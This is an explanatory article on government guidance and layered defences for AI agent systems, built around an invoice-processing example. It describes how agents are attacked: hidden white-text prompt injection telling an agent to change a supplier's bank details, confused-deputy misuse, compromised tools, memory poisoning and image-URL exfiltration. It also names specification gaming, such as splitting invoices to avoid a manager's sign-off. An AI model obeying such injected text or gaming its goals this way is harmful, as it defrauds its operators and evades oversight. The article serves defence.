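# Government reference architectures and checklists for securing AI agent systems

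## AI agents, layered defence and the documents governments write

An AI agent system is one or more AI models together with the software that lets them use tools and take actions towards a goal. Organisations use them to write code, answer customers, patch computers and handle purchases. Securing one requires ordinary computer security, but it also raises a newer problem because the agent reads material that strangers wrote and then acts with permissions its owner gave it. Since 2025, government agencies in the United States and allied countries have published a growing amount of advice on this. Much of it recommends layered defence, also called defence in depth, which means using several overlapping safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm.

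### The parts of an agent

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". This scaffolding is also called a harness. By itself, the model can only take in text or images and produce text. The harness acts on that text. It keeps track of the plan, stores notes in a memory, runs the tools the model calls and feeds the results back to the model. A tool is any function that the harness can run for the model, such as a database search or a program that sends email. Permissions determine what the tools can access.

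The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote in 2026, lists much the same parts. It adds that some agents can create sub-agents for particular subtasks.

In its request, NIST wanted advice on systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system itself. It left out chatbots, although they also have a model and often a memory and a search function, and systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions about them. An agent's wrong output may itself be an action, so it can do harm without a person acting on it, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer. A chatbot easily becomes an agent, for example when somebody connects it to a tool that sends email and lets it decide when to use the tool.

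### An invoice agent

Suppose a company receives several hundred invoices a month by email and sets up an agent to process them. Each email starts the agent. The harness gives the model the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the text of the email with its attachment. The model requests a search of the contract database for the supplier. The harness runs the search under the agent's own account and adds the contract to the model's input. The model compares prices, quantities and bank details, then makes a second request, to prepare a payment in the accounting system. A member of the finance staff looks at the prepared payment and releases it.

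The model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email through the same channel, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the first as orders and the second as information. The accounting system has a similar weakness because it checks the agent's account, not who prompted the request.

### How such an agent can do harm

Indirect prompt injection exploits the shared channel by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads and then follows. A supplier's PDF could carry a line in white type on a white page, telling the agent to replace the supplier's bank details and note that somebody has already verified the change. Unlike the false information in an ordinary fake invoice, which might fool a clerk as easily as an agent, the hidden line is a command that depends on a model reading it. The attacker needs no password, only an address that the agent reads. The six agencies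 give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and note that web search results can also contain hostile instructions.

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. This can be done with an ordinary request, without hidden text. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both and nothing checks whether the person asking may delete logs. The invoice agent would have the same flaw if a sales trainee with no access to contracts could ask it what a supplier charges. Prompt injection from outside is often a confused-deputy attack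 too. For example, the supplier has no rights in the accounting system and uses the agent's.

Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools. The agencies describe a procurement agent, similar to the invoice agent, with broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. Its owner reviewed those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action happened under a trusted identity. For the invoice agent, the compromised tool might be a currency converter. Its output goes into the model's input, so it can return instructions along with the exchange rate. An attacker can also publish a new malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. According to the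 agencies, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the attacker can use the description to make the tool more likely to be picked.

AI agents can cause harm even when nobody attacks them. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. This is specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. An invoice agent told to avoid late-payment fees might split a large invoice in two so that each half falls below the amount that requires a manager's signature. NIST treats harm from uncompromised models as a separate category from attacks through data and from models with deliberately planted backdoors.

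These illustrations make the failures plausible but do not show how often they happen. They can still inform the choice of defence. A filter that looks for malicious text in incoming email might stop the injection, but not the insider's polite request or the split invoice, which contain no malicious text. Limits on what the agent's account can do reduce the possible damage whatever the cause, but an agent that can prepare payments can still prepare a wrong one. The company might therefore combine an email filter, an account that cannot release payments or edit bank details, and an employee who compares each payment with the contract. How much the combination helps depends on whether the layers tend to fail together.

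### Five kinds of document

Advice of this sort appears in several kinds of official document, and people use their names loosely. The US Department of Defense (DoD) had this problem with the term "reference architecture", which its *Reference Architecture Description* says has various meanings and "very little common guidance". The documents are easiest to tell apart by what a practitioner can do with each.

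A reference architecture is a reusable description of the components of a type of system, the boundaries between them, and where each protection sits. An engineer can use it to decide what to build. Under one of the definitions in NIST's glossary, an architecture describes all the components of an acceptable solution but allows some details to vary with cost or local conditions, which is about the right level of detail. AcqNotes' *Reference Architecture*, a page on a defence acquisition site, lists other benefits, including a common language and a proven pattern for validating a finished design.

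A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and someone can assess, and a control catalogue is a general list of controls. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, covers security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind. Because it is so broad, a team with one invoice agent would have to work out for itself which of the several hundred controls matter and how they apply to a language model.

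A control overlay selects and adapts security controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. NIST is still developing the series.

Frameworks are more general. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what an organisation should achieve in managing AI risk. A profile adapts a framework to a particular technology or sector, as NIST has done for generative AI. Managers can use a profile to set priorities and find gaps, but it usually does not specify which settings an engineer should change.

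Finally, a checklist is a list of specific questions about one system. It is useful to an auditor only if somebody else can verify the answers, so a good checklist also specifies the evidence for each answer, which can be a record, a setting or a test result.

Least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires, can appear in all five. The wordings in this table are illustrations, not quotations.

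| Document | Main use | How least privilege might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Reference architecture | Laying out the system | Every tool call goes through a policy enforcement point, which blocks it or lets it through. A separate policy decision point decides which, from the agent's identity and current task. The model holds no passwords or keys. |
| Control catalogue | Looking up safeguards | The organisation gives people, and programs acting for them, only the access that their work requires. |
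| Control overlay | Choosing and adapting safeguards for agents | Apply the least-privilege control to each tool separately. Give each agent its own account, with credentials that expire when the task ends. |
| Framework profile | Setting priorities | The organisation knows what each agent can reach and keeps that access to a minimum. High priority where agents handle money. |
| Checklist | Verifying one system | Can the invoice agent's account release a payment or change a supplier's bank details? Expected answer: no. Evidence: the account's current permissions, and a test in which both attempts failed. |

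Only the checklist entry produces a fact about a particular agent. The architecture entry specifies where the check happens, which the others leave out. The location matters a good deal because, if the model itself checks whether a tool call is permitted, an injected instruction that misleads the model can also make the check fail.

Some documents fit more than one row of the table. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is mostly a collection of recommended practices, with some architecture, such as a central policy decision point that checks every request. Its appendix of prerequisites comes closest to a checklist. One item is "Limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". This is sound advice, but the appendix does not specify what evidence would satisfy an assessor that a company had followed it.

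### The bodies behind the documents

NIST writes standards and guidelines but does not police companies. Its AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and securing commercial AI. It helps to write security guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

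NIST also runs the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with technology companies to build example solutions and publishes guides to them. Outside NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that is also responsible for securing national security systems. CISA and the NSA wrote *Careful adoption* with their counterparts abroad: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

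### "AI", "SI" and what is compulsory

CAISSI got its name from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

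The change is in vocabulary. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of SI, which refers back to the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition would include a spam filter. An "SI agent" in a NIST draft is therefore an AI agent, and need not be superintelligent in the older sense of having an intellect beyond human abilities.

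The main nuisance for practitioners is searching for documents. NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026 but left earlier publications unaltered, so material from the project now exists under both names. Giella found both terms in use on the websites of several federal departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and the federal order does not bind agencies in other countries.

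Under either name, NIST's guidance does not by itself bind a private company. NIST wrote in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that the replies would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices". Such guidance becomes compulsory when a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. US federal agencies, for example, have to use SP 800-53 for most of their information systems under a mandatory federal standard, and their contractors often take on the same controls through their contracts. The company with the invoice agent has no such duty unless a regulator imposes one or the company accepts one in a contract, perhaps with a large customer or an insurer.

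## How layers of defence work together, and when they fail together

Suppose the company with the invoice agent has built every layer that security guides commonly recommend when the supplier's email arrives. The hidden line of white text in its PDF contains an instruction to use new bank details and a note that the finance team has already verified them. We can follow this email through the layers in order, assuming at each one that the earlier layers have failed.

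### One email, layer by layer

The email reaches an input filter first. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters that examine a message's content from filters that examine its source. A content filter may be a list of suspicious phrases or a small model trained to spot instructions where only data belongs. A source filter accepts mail only from known addresses. Phrase lists are weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Removing text that a human reader could not see would catch this line, but the attacker can move it into the small print. A source filter fails if the attacker has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. No filter for instructions will catch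 an email that simply states a false account number, which Kim and colleagues class as a different attack, malicious data injection.

If the line gets through, the model may still ignore it. Developers train models on examples of injected instructions and mark where untrusted text begins and ends. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a firm boundary. In a database, a programmer can send the command and the user's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. David C explains that a language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. According to *AgentSys* (2026), models become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions in context, although training against injection has the opposite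 effect. The model also cannot check whether the finance team verified anything.

Suppose the model now requests the change of bank details. The harness may be tracking which data is untrusted. It labels everything from the email, the label follows the data into whatever the agent derives from it, and a rule stops labelled data from determining certain actions. Kim and colleagues call this information flow control or taint tracking. An invoice agent has to act on numbers from strangers, so blocking all untrusted data would block every invoice, and the company needs exceptions. The email may supply the amount and the invoice number, for example, but the account number must come from the contract database. That rule stops the hidden line from changing the account number, but it doesn't catch a false amount, because the label records where a number came from and not whether it is right. Labels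 also tend to spread until the agent can do almost nothing, a problem known as label creep.

The company could go further and split the work between two models. One reads the email, has no tools and can only fill in a fixed form with fields such as supplier, amount and date. The other has the tools and sees only the form. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) recommends this arrangement and calls the two models the inspector and the executor. An instruction hidden in the email can still corrupt a field, but it can't pass a new command to the executor, provided that the form has no free-text box.

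The request next reaches the policy enforcement point, which holds it while the policy decision point compares it with the company's rules. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a spending limit that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. A rule can also depend on earlier events, for example by blocking outgoing email after the agent has read something from a suspicious source. The most important rule for the invoice agent is that no agent may change a supplier's bank details. But an invoice padded by 4% may comply with every rule the company has written if the contract allows for price adjustments. The enforcement point also checks only the traffic that passes through it. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that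 guardrails that inspect ordinary web requests can no longer inspect the traffic once a connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way exchange.

Even if nobody wrote the rule about bank details, the accounting system still checks the agent's credentials. The OpenID Foundation's main recommendation is to give each agent its own identity instead of letting it borrow an employee's. The agent's credentials should also name the person or organisation it acts for, which would let the contract database refuse a sales trainee who asks the agent what a supplier charges. Most of the agent's access tokens, the digital passes it presents to other systems, should expire within minutes and cover only the operation at hand. The foundation's members have found tokens with four-month lifetimes stored for agents to use. Mostafavi proposes limiting each token to less than 60 seconds and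 a single tool operation. An agent whose token covers only "prepare a payment to this supplier" cannot edit the supplier's record. But a token that does cover bank details is valid no matter who prompted the request, and a short lifetime does not stop an injection that acts immediately.

The sandbox and the network limits would matter more if the hidden line had asked for something else. A sandbox can limit the damage from a PDF that exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. If the agent can connect only to listed addresses, it cannot send the contract database directly to a stranger's server. Mostafavi describes a way round this. The injected text gets the agent to include an image in its reply, with confidential data written into the image's web address. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically, which delivers the data. Limits on the agent's connections do not prevent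 this, because the browser makes the request. They also do not prevent the change of bank details, because it goes to the accounting system, which is a permitted destination. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) sets sandboxing aside to concentrate on the problems it cannot solve.

A finance employee now reviews the prepared payment. The screen shows the new account and a note saying the finance team has verified it. The attacker wrote that note to convince whoever reviews the payment. Comparing the payment with the agent's summary gives the employee no independent evidence, because both come from the same compromised source. The employee can get evidence the attacker has not touched by checking the signed contract or phoning the supplier on a number taken from it.

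Logging does not stop attacks, but it may reveal one before it succeeds. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their wording, so failed tool calls can be an early sign. The OpenID Foundation wants logs to record the agent, the person behind the request, the permission granted, its time window and the final decision at the enforcement point. If an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log cannot show which of them acted. The foundation's members report that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. Giving agents their own identities does not guarantee a complete record. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites a test of audit logs in which every agent framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence of what had caused what.

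Once somebody notices, the company has to stop the agent and repair the damage. The OpenID Foundation asks for a kill switch that immediately revokes one agent's identity while leaving the employee's account and other agents running. The switch also has to cancel refresh tokens, since an agent can exchange them for new access tokens. To repair the damage already done, the company needs an earlier copy of the supplier's record, a list of everything the agent changed after reading the email, and a bank that can still recall the money. It also has to clean the agent's memory. Díaz and colleagues warn that an injected "fact" in memory can influence later, unrelated work, so a stored note that the new account is verified could lead the agent to undo the repair a month later.

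### Fixed rules and model judgement

Some of these layers depend on a model's judgement: the trained filter, the model's own resistance, and any monitor that checks the agent's plans for trouble. Others enforce a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as the list of permitted addresses, the scope of a token or the ban on editing bank details. Layers with the same name can be of either kind. Kim and colleagues found that some data-tracking systems use ordinary code to carry the labels, while others use a language model to read the record of the agent's actions and judge where the data went. In Xiang and colleagues' architecture, the policy enforcer can be a program or a model.

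The case for having at least one fixed rule outside the model is that the model has no boundary between instructions and data. Anyone who can write to its input can influence its output and can keep trying new wordings. A second model that checks the first by reading the same email has the same weakness. Code that enforces a fixed rule doesn't read the email. It refuses a request to change a bank record, whatever wording led to the request. Because the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, the company can test the rule before deployment and an auditor can repeat the test. Such rules limit the damage even when an attack on the model fully succeeds. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if the remaining risk is intolerable.

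I find no flaw in the argument as far as it goes, but it has conditions.

The attacker must not be able to write the facts that the rule checks. Suppose the rule allows a change of bank details whenever the record contains a verification note. Although the rule is fixed, the hidden line defeats it because the agent writes the note. The rule has to check something the agent cannot write, such as a confirmation that an employee enters under their own login. It also has to cover every route into the accounting system, including easily overlooked ones such as the bulk import function.

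David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's email may not edit supplier records, because the stranger may not. Taken literally, the rule would also bar the invoice agent from the contract database. The company could comply by having the model extract the figures and having ordinary code look up the contract and check the figures against it. This would be safer but would leave the agent little to do.

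### What the rules cost

That loss of usefulness is the main objection to fixed rules. In some designs, the agent writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted and must then follow it. Xiang and colleagues argue that such agents break easily, because a missing file or an outdated interface can make the plan fail even without an attacker. When an agent is debugging software, nobody can list in advance the files it will need. An invoice agent would have the same problem with a credit note, a password-protected PDF or a supplier that has just merged with another. Xiang and colleagues add that benchmarks understate this problem. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test of prompt injection, require a change of plan or policy, so a rigid agent can still score well.

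The position paper therefore proposes letting the agent revise its plan and permissions as it works. One component writes both, an approver checks them, an executor turns the plan into requests, and an enforcer allows or blocks each request. This is risky because untrusted material can now influence the permissions. Where only a model can judge whether a revision is reasonable, that model would receive a short structured description of the proposed change and never the raw email. This gives an attacker less opportunity to influence the judgement, but some influence may remain because the proposal may itself reflect what the agent read. The paper argues for the design but does not measure how well it resists attacks.

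Rules are also hard to write. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be exactly what the user wants, or it may be a leak, and a simple rule cannot separate the two cases. Suppliers also have genuine reasons to change banks, so if the company forbids the agent to edit bank details, an employee has to make each legitimate change. That is probably worth the extra work for a rare and dangerous operation, but it would not be for every invoice with an unfamiliar line item.

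Cases that no rule settles usually go to a person, and people get tired of reviewing them. Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a month and refers 5% of them, and one fraudulent email arrives each year. The employee sees 240 referrals a year, of which at most one is the fraud. Agents that perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a session produce far more prompts, and the OpenID Foundation warns that users then approve them by reflex. It prefers that people decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take and when it must stop and ask. Xiang and colleagues would also leave inherently ambiguous questions to people. For example, even a better model would have to ask someone whether "consultancy, as discussed" refers to something the company ordered.

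### The arithmetic of layers

The usual argument for accepting these drawbacks is that adding layers multiplies down the chance of a successful attack. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack passes all of them is the product of the shares of attacks that each one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says what a layer is worth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with a set of independent safeguards that all fail together once in ten billion times, which is the rate for five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time.

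The general formula does not assume independence. For three layers A, B and C:

P(passes all three) = P(passes A) × P(passes B, given that it passed A) × P(passes C, given that it passed A and B)

In an invented example, an attack's chance of getting past each layer is 0.2 for the filter, 0.1 for the model's training and 0.05 for a monitor. If the layers are independent, its chance of getting past all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.001. If instead 2% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three layers, and the other 98% face the original odds, the overall chance is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, so this small shared weakness makes success about 21 times as likely.

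Testing each layer separately would not reveal this. The filter would miss 21.6% of attacks, the training 11.8% and the monitor 6.9%, all slightly worse than before. Multiplying those rates gives about 0.18%, roughly a twelfth of the true figure. To measure that figure, testers have to send the same attacks through the whole system and count how many get past all three layers.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The table shows how many attempts give the attacker at least an even chance of succeeding, and what a fourth layer would add.

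| Layers | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.001 | 693 |
| Three layers, with 2% of attacks defeating all of them | 0.021 | 33 |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that misses 5% of other attacks but shares the weakness | 0.020 | 35 |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that misses 5% of all attacks, including the 2% | 0.001 | 661 |

The fourth layer misses 5% of ordinary attacks in both of the last two rows, but it barely reduces the risk in one and cuts it by a factor of 20 in the other. A company choosing its next safeguard should therefore care less about the product's advertised detection rate than about whether it catches attacks that the existing layers miss.

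Real attempts are not independent either. An attacker who finds one of the 2% that succeed can reuse it, and it will probably keep working until somebody fixes the weakness. A thousand malicious invoices sent to one company would be conspicuous, but an attacker could send one each to a thousand companies that use the same agent product, and no company would see a pattern in its own logs.

### Why layers fail together

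Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on the problem of safety layers failing together. They require layers to be independent so that a "common cause failure" cannot defeat several at once, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains. The paper cautions that hardware redundancy does not carry over well to software, and that the failure probability of an AI safeguard is harder to estimate. A second copy of a model has the same weaknesses as the first from the start, so it does not provide the backup that a second pump does when the first wears out.

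This makes it risky to use one model as both agent and monitor. If the wording in the PDF misleads the agent, it may well mislead a monitor that runs on the same model and reads the same text. Using a different model for the monitor reduces this risk less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, write 48 versions of one program from the same specification. The versions had many failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. None of this evidence concerns prompt injection directly, but it suggests that a company should measure how often its agent and monitor fail on the same inputs before it multiplies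 their miss rates.

Fixed-rule layers can also fail for the same reason. The data-tracking rule and the finance employee may both rely on the contract database, so an attacker who can edit that database defeats both. One administrator's account may control the policy rules, the tokens and the logs. Several layers may let requests through when something breaks. The OpenID Foundation therefore wants systems to refuse access when they cannot verify whom to trust, and not to fall back silently on old keys or manual settings.

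Sometimes one layer damages another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a sanitiser that strips safety instructions from text that a later guardrail depends on. In the invoice agent, a filter might remove the white text and discard the original PDF. The payment might be safe, but the security team would lose its evidence of the attack.

### Several agents

Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with four: one reads the email, one checks the contract, one prepares the payment and one writes a summary for the finance employee. This could improve security, because the agent that reads strangers' text no longer needs access to the accounting system. But the payment agent now takes its instructions from another agent, and it may trust those instructions more than it would trust an email. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by Lupinacci and colleagues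 in which every agent was vulnerable to exploits of this trust.

Handoffs also obscure who asked for what. The accounting system may receive only the payment agent's request, with no trace of the earlier agents or the email that started the chain. The OpenID Foundation recommends that each handoff pass on the original requester's identity and reduce the permissions, so that no agent can do more than the one that called it. Otherwise, an attacker who can impersonate both the email agent and the payment agent has the combined powers of the two. Signed messages make impersonation harder, but Chu notes that a compromised agent can still put a valid signature on a harmful message.

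Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. Mostafavi describes how agents further down a chain accept an earlier agent's error as fact and build on it. If each of four agents handles 98% of invoices correctly and nobody checks the handoffs, about 92% come out right. A fixed check after the contract stage, such as confirming that the total equals quantity times price, would stop some of the errors there.

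Mostafavi and Chu disagree about whether having agents vote would help. Mostafavi recommends Byzantine fault tolerance, a long-established family of protocols that lets a group reach the right decision if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. Tolerating one bad agent therefore takes four agents in all. Chu objects that the classical guarantees assume predictable members and a fixed number of faults, whereas language models vary their answers and a malicious message can spread from agent to agent. Chu's argument is the more convincing one when the agents are alike, because four copies of one model that read the same PDF could all be misled by the same line and vote unanimously for the wrong decision. Chu suggests using different model families for different agents, which should help to the extent that their errors differ.

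### How surveys divide the layers

Researchers have no standard list of layers. Chhabra and colleagues sort threats by type, with prompt injection in one category and threats between agents in another. Chu objects that attacks of the same type can need defences in different places, so a designer cannot tell from the type where to put a control. Other surveys are organised around the system or its defences.

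| Survey | How it divides the defences | Where the ban on editing bank details would go |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Four groups: protection while the agent runs, secure design, identity and access, and hardening of models and tools | Identity and access |
| Mostafavi | Four layers: screening of inputs, memory, sandboxing with least privilege, and communication between agents | Sandboxing with least privilege |
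| Chu | Seven layers, from the model up to governance, each crossed with four time scales | Tool execution, immediate attacks |

Kim and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for choosing a mechanism, because it sets out design options and known weaknesses for each. It is based on 128 papers, 60 of them about defences. Mostafavi's scheme is the closest to a blueprint, but some of its claims are too strong. For example, it proposes to eliminate poisoning of an agent's memory by cryptographically signing stored items. A signature shows who supplied an item and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the item is true, because a genuine supplier can send a dishonest invoice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) presents a simpler scheme, with protections for three stages of the agent's work: perceiving, planning and acting. It treats these protections as complementary,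 so a strong one at one stage does not make up for a missing one at another.

Chu adds a distinction based on when an attack takes effect: immediately, later in the same session, in a later session through the agent's memory, or at no predictable point, as with a hidden trigger in the model or a gradual drift in behaviour. The supplier's email could work in the third way, by planting a note in the agent's memory this month that the new account is verified. Next month, the agent would pay an invoice that contains nothing malicious into that account. A monitor that examines one session at a time would miss the attack because neither session contains all of it.

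Crossing seven layers with four time scales gives 28 combinations, and Chu found no published defence for seven of them. Three of the seven have documented attacks:

- attacks through tools that lie dormant or build up gradually
- attacks of the same slow kind on coordination between agents
- attacks through the supply chain of tools and models that carry over from one session to another

A tampered currency converter might plant a false note in the agent's memory for later use. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant, so nobody can compare how well the proposed defences against them work.

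The exact count of undefended combinations deserves little weight. Chu sorted the papers alone and does not claim that any cell is accurate to better than one paper, and an earlier passage lists only four such combinations. The survey also covers few papers on defences, 18 by one count and 15 by another, and omits most of the unpublished defences that companies use. The broader pattern, that there is less research on defences against slower attacks, is more believable because it does not depend on any one cell.

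Even when a combination is empty, another defence may still stop the attack. Chu argues that a defence that examines only one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is true almost by definition, but few harmful attacks stay confined to one layer. The poisoned note sits in memory, where the accounting system cannot detect it, but the theft can only happen if the agent eventually requests a payment to the wrong account. A rule that checks the account against the signed contract would block that request, no matter how old the note was.

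The surveys offer less help once a payment has gone out. Neither Kim and colleagues' table of mechanisms nor Chu's 15 classes of defence includes restoring altered records or reversing an agent's actions, so a company that based its layers on either would have to add rollback itself.

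## What NIST has published on agent security and what is missing

The surveys describe a dozen possible layers, but companies have no official list of the ones their agents need. NIST intends to supply such lists in its SP 800-53 control overlays. Two of the five overlays it has proposed would cover agents, but by early December 2026 it had not published a draft of either.

### The control overlays

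An overlay selects and adapts controls, and it can also fill in blanks in them, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST has proposed two overlays for agents and others for generative AI assistants, predictive AI and AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that plans and carries out tasks with limited human supervision, and says a multi-agent system also has to coordinate the work of its agents. The invoice agent would come under the single-agent overlay until the company split it into four agents. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

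The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and set a target of April to June for the first full drafts. On 2 December the project page still had only the outline. NIST plans an overview, IR 8605, followed by four volumes. The last, IR 8605D, covers both agent cases, so three other volumes will have to come out before it unless NIST changes the order. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

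The outline is still worth reading, because NIST will probably write the agent volume in the same way. NIST first matches each attack in its own taxonomy to controls that would counter it. It then works out which of those controls an organisation should already have, and finally adapts the controls to the use case. Each entry gives the control's number, the stage of the model's life at which it applies, any assumptions, the adapted text and the attacks it addresses.

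NIST assumes that the organisation has rated the system as "moderate impact", meaning that a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and has already put in place the moderate baseline, a standard selection of nearly 300 controls and enhancements. Most federal agencies have done this for many systems, but a small company may not have. A private firm that used the overlay as its whole checklist would miss much of the baseline. In some places, NIST may list an enhancement to a control but leave out the control itself. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption and intends to revisit it.

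The outline has full sample entries for eleven controls, five of which are in the moderate baseline. Each entry adds explanatory discussion without changing what the control requires. The entry on vulnerability scanning also fills in a blank in the control, so that the organisation should scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals it chooses. If the agent overlay follows this pattern, engineers will get useful explanation, but auditors will assess much the same requirements as before.

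The sample entry for least privilege comes closest to addressing agents. NIST applies the principle to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving separate identities to services that often share an account. This would help the invoice agent. But the entry is about protecting a predictive model, so it does not cover which tools an agent may call, or whether its access should be reduced after it reads an email from a stranger.

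Some of the advice would not work for agents. In the entry on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers detect SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a form field. This is sensible for a model that predicts machine failures from sensor readings, because a temperature field should never contain a command. But an agent's input is ordinary language, and David C argued that the comparison with SQL injection does not hold there.

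A company that cannot wait for NIST's overlay could assemble a provisional one from the control numbers in the outline. Access enforcement (AC-03) corresponds to the policy enforcement point, process isolation (SC-39) to the sandbox, and preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) to limits on the agent's network connections. Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) cover what happens when a check fails. A federal contractor can cite these controls in a security plan today because the control catalogue is final. The contractor would have to write the agent-specific details, and perhaps rewrite them when NIST publishes its own.

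### A taxonomy of attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102), the document that the agent overlay will probably need first. It succeeds the AI 100-2 series, from which NIST took the list of attacks for its predictive overlay. Hamin and colleagues (2026), from NIST, Northeastern University, ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote the draft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

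In its announcement, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agent systems and their mitigations. A new index lists attacks on agents separately, so other documents can refer to a specific one. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

Standard names help a security team check its threat model against the index for attacks it forgot. If two companies report the same kind of attack under the same name, someone can count the reports together. The team could also follow NIST's own method and match each attack in the index to a control, which would give it a rough agent overlay some months before the official one. It would probably have to revise the references later, because the final version may differ from the draft. A taxonomy doesn't show which attacks to prioritize. It can list an attack through a poisoned currency converter beside one through an email, but the company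 still needs evidence of how often each occurs and which defences work.

### Guidance for managers and model developers

The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, is for people who run a security programme. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and discussed it at the January workshop for which it wrote the overlay outline. The profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to three concerns: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It proposes a priority for each outcome. A security manager could use it to argue for making an inventory of the company's agents before buying another filter, but it would not help an engineer decide where in the invoice agent to check a payment.

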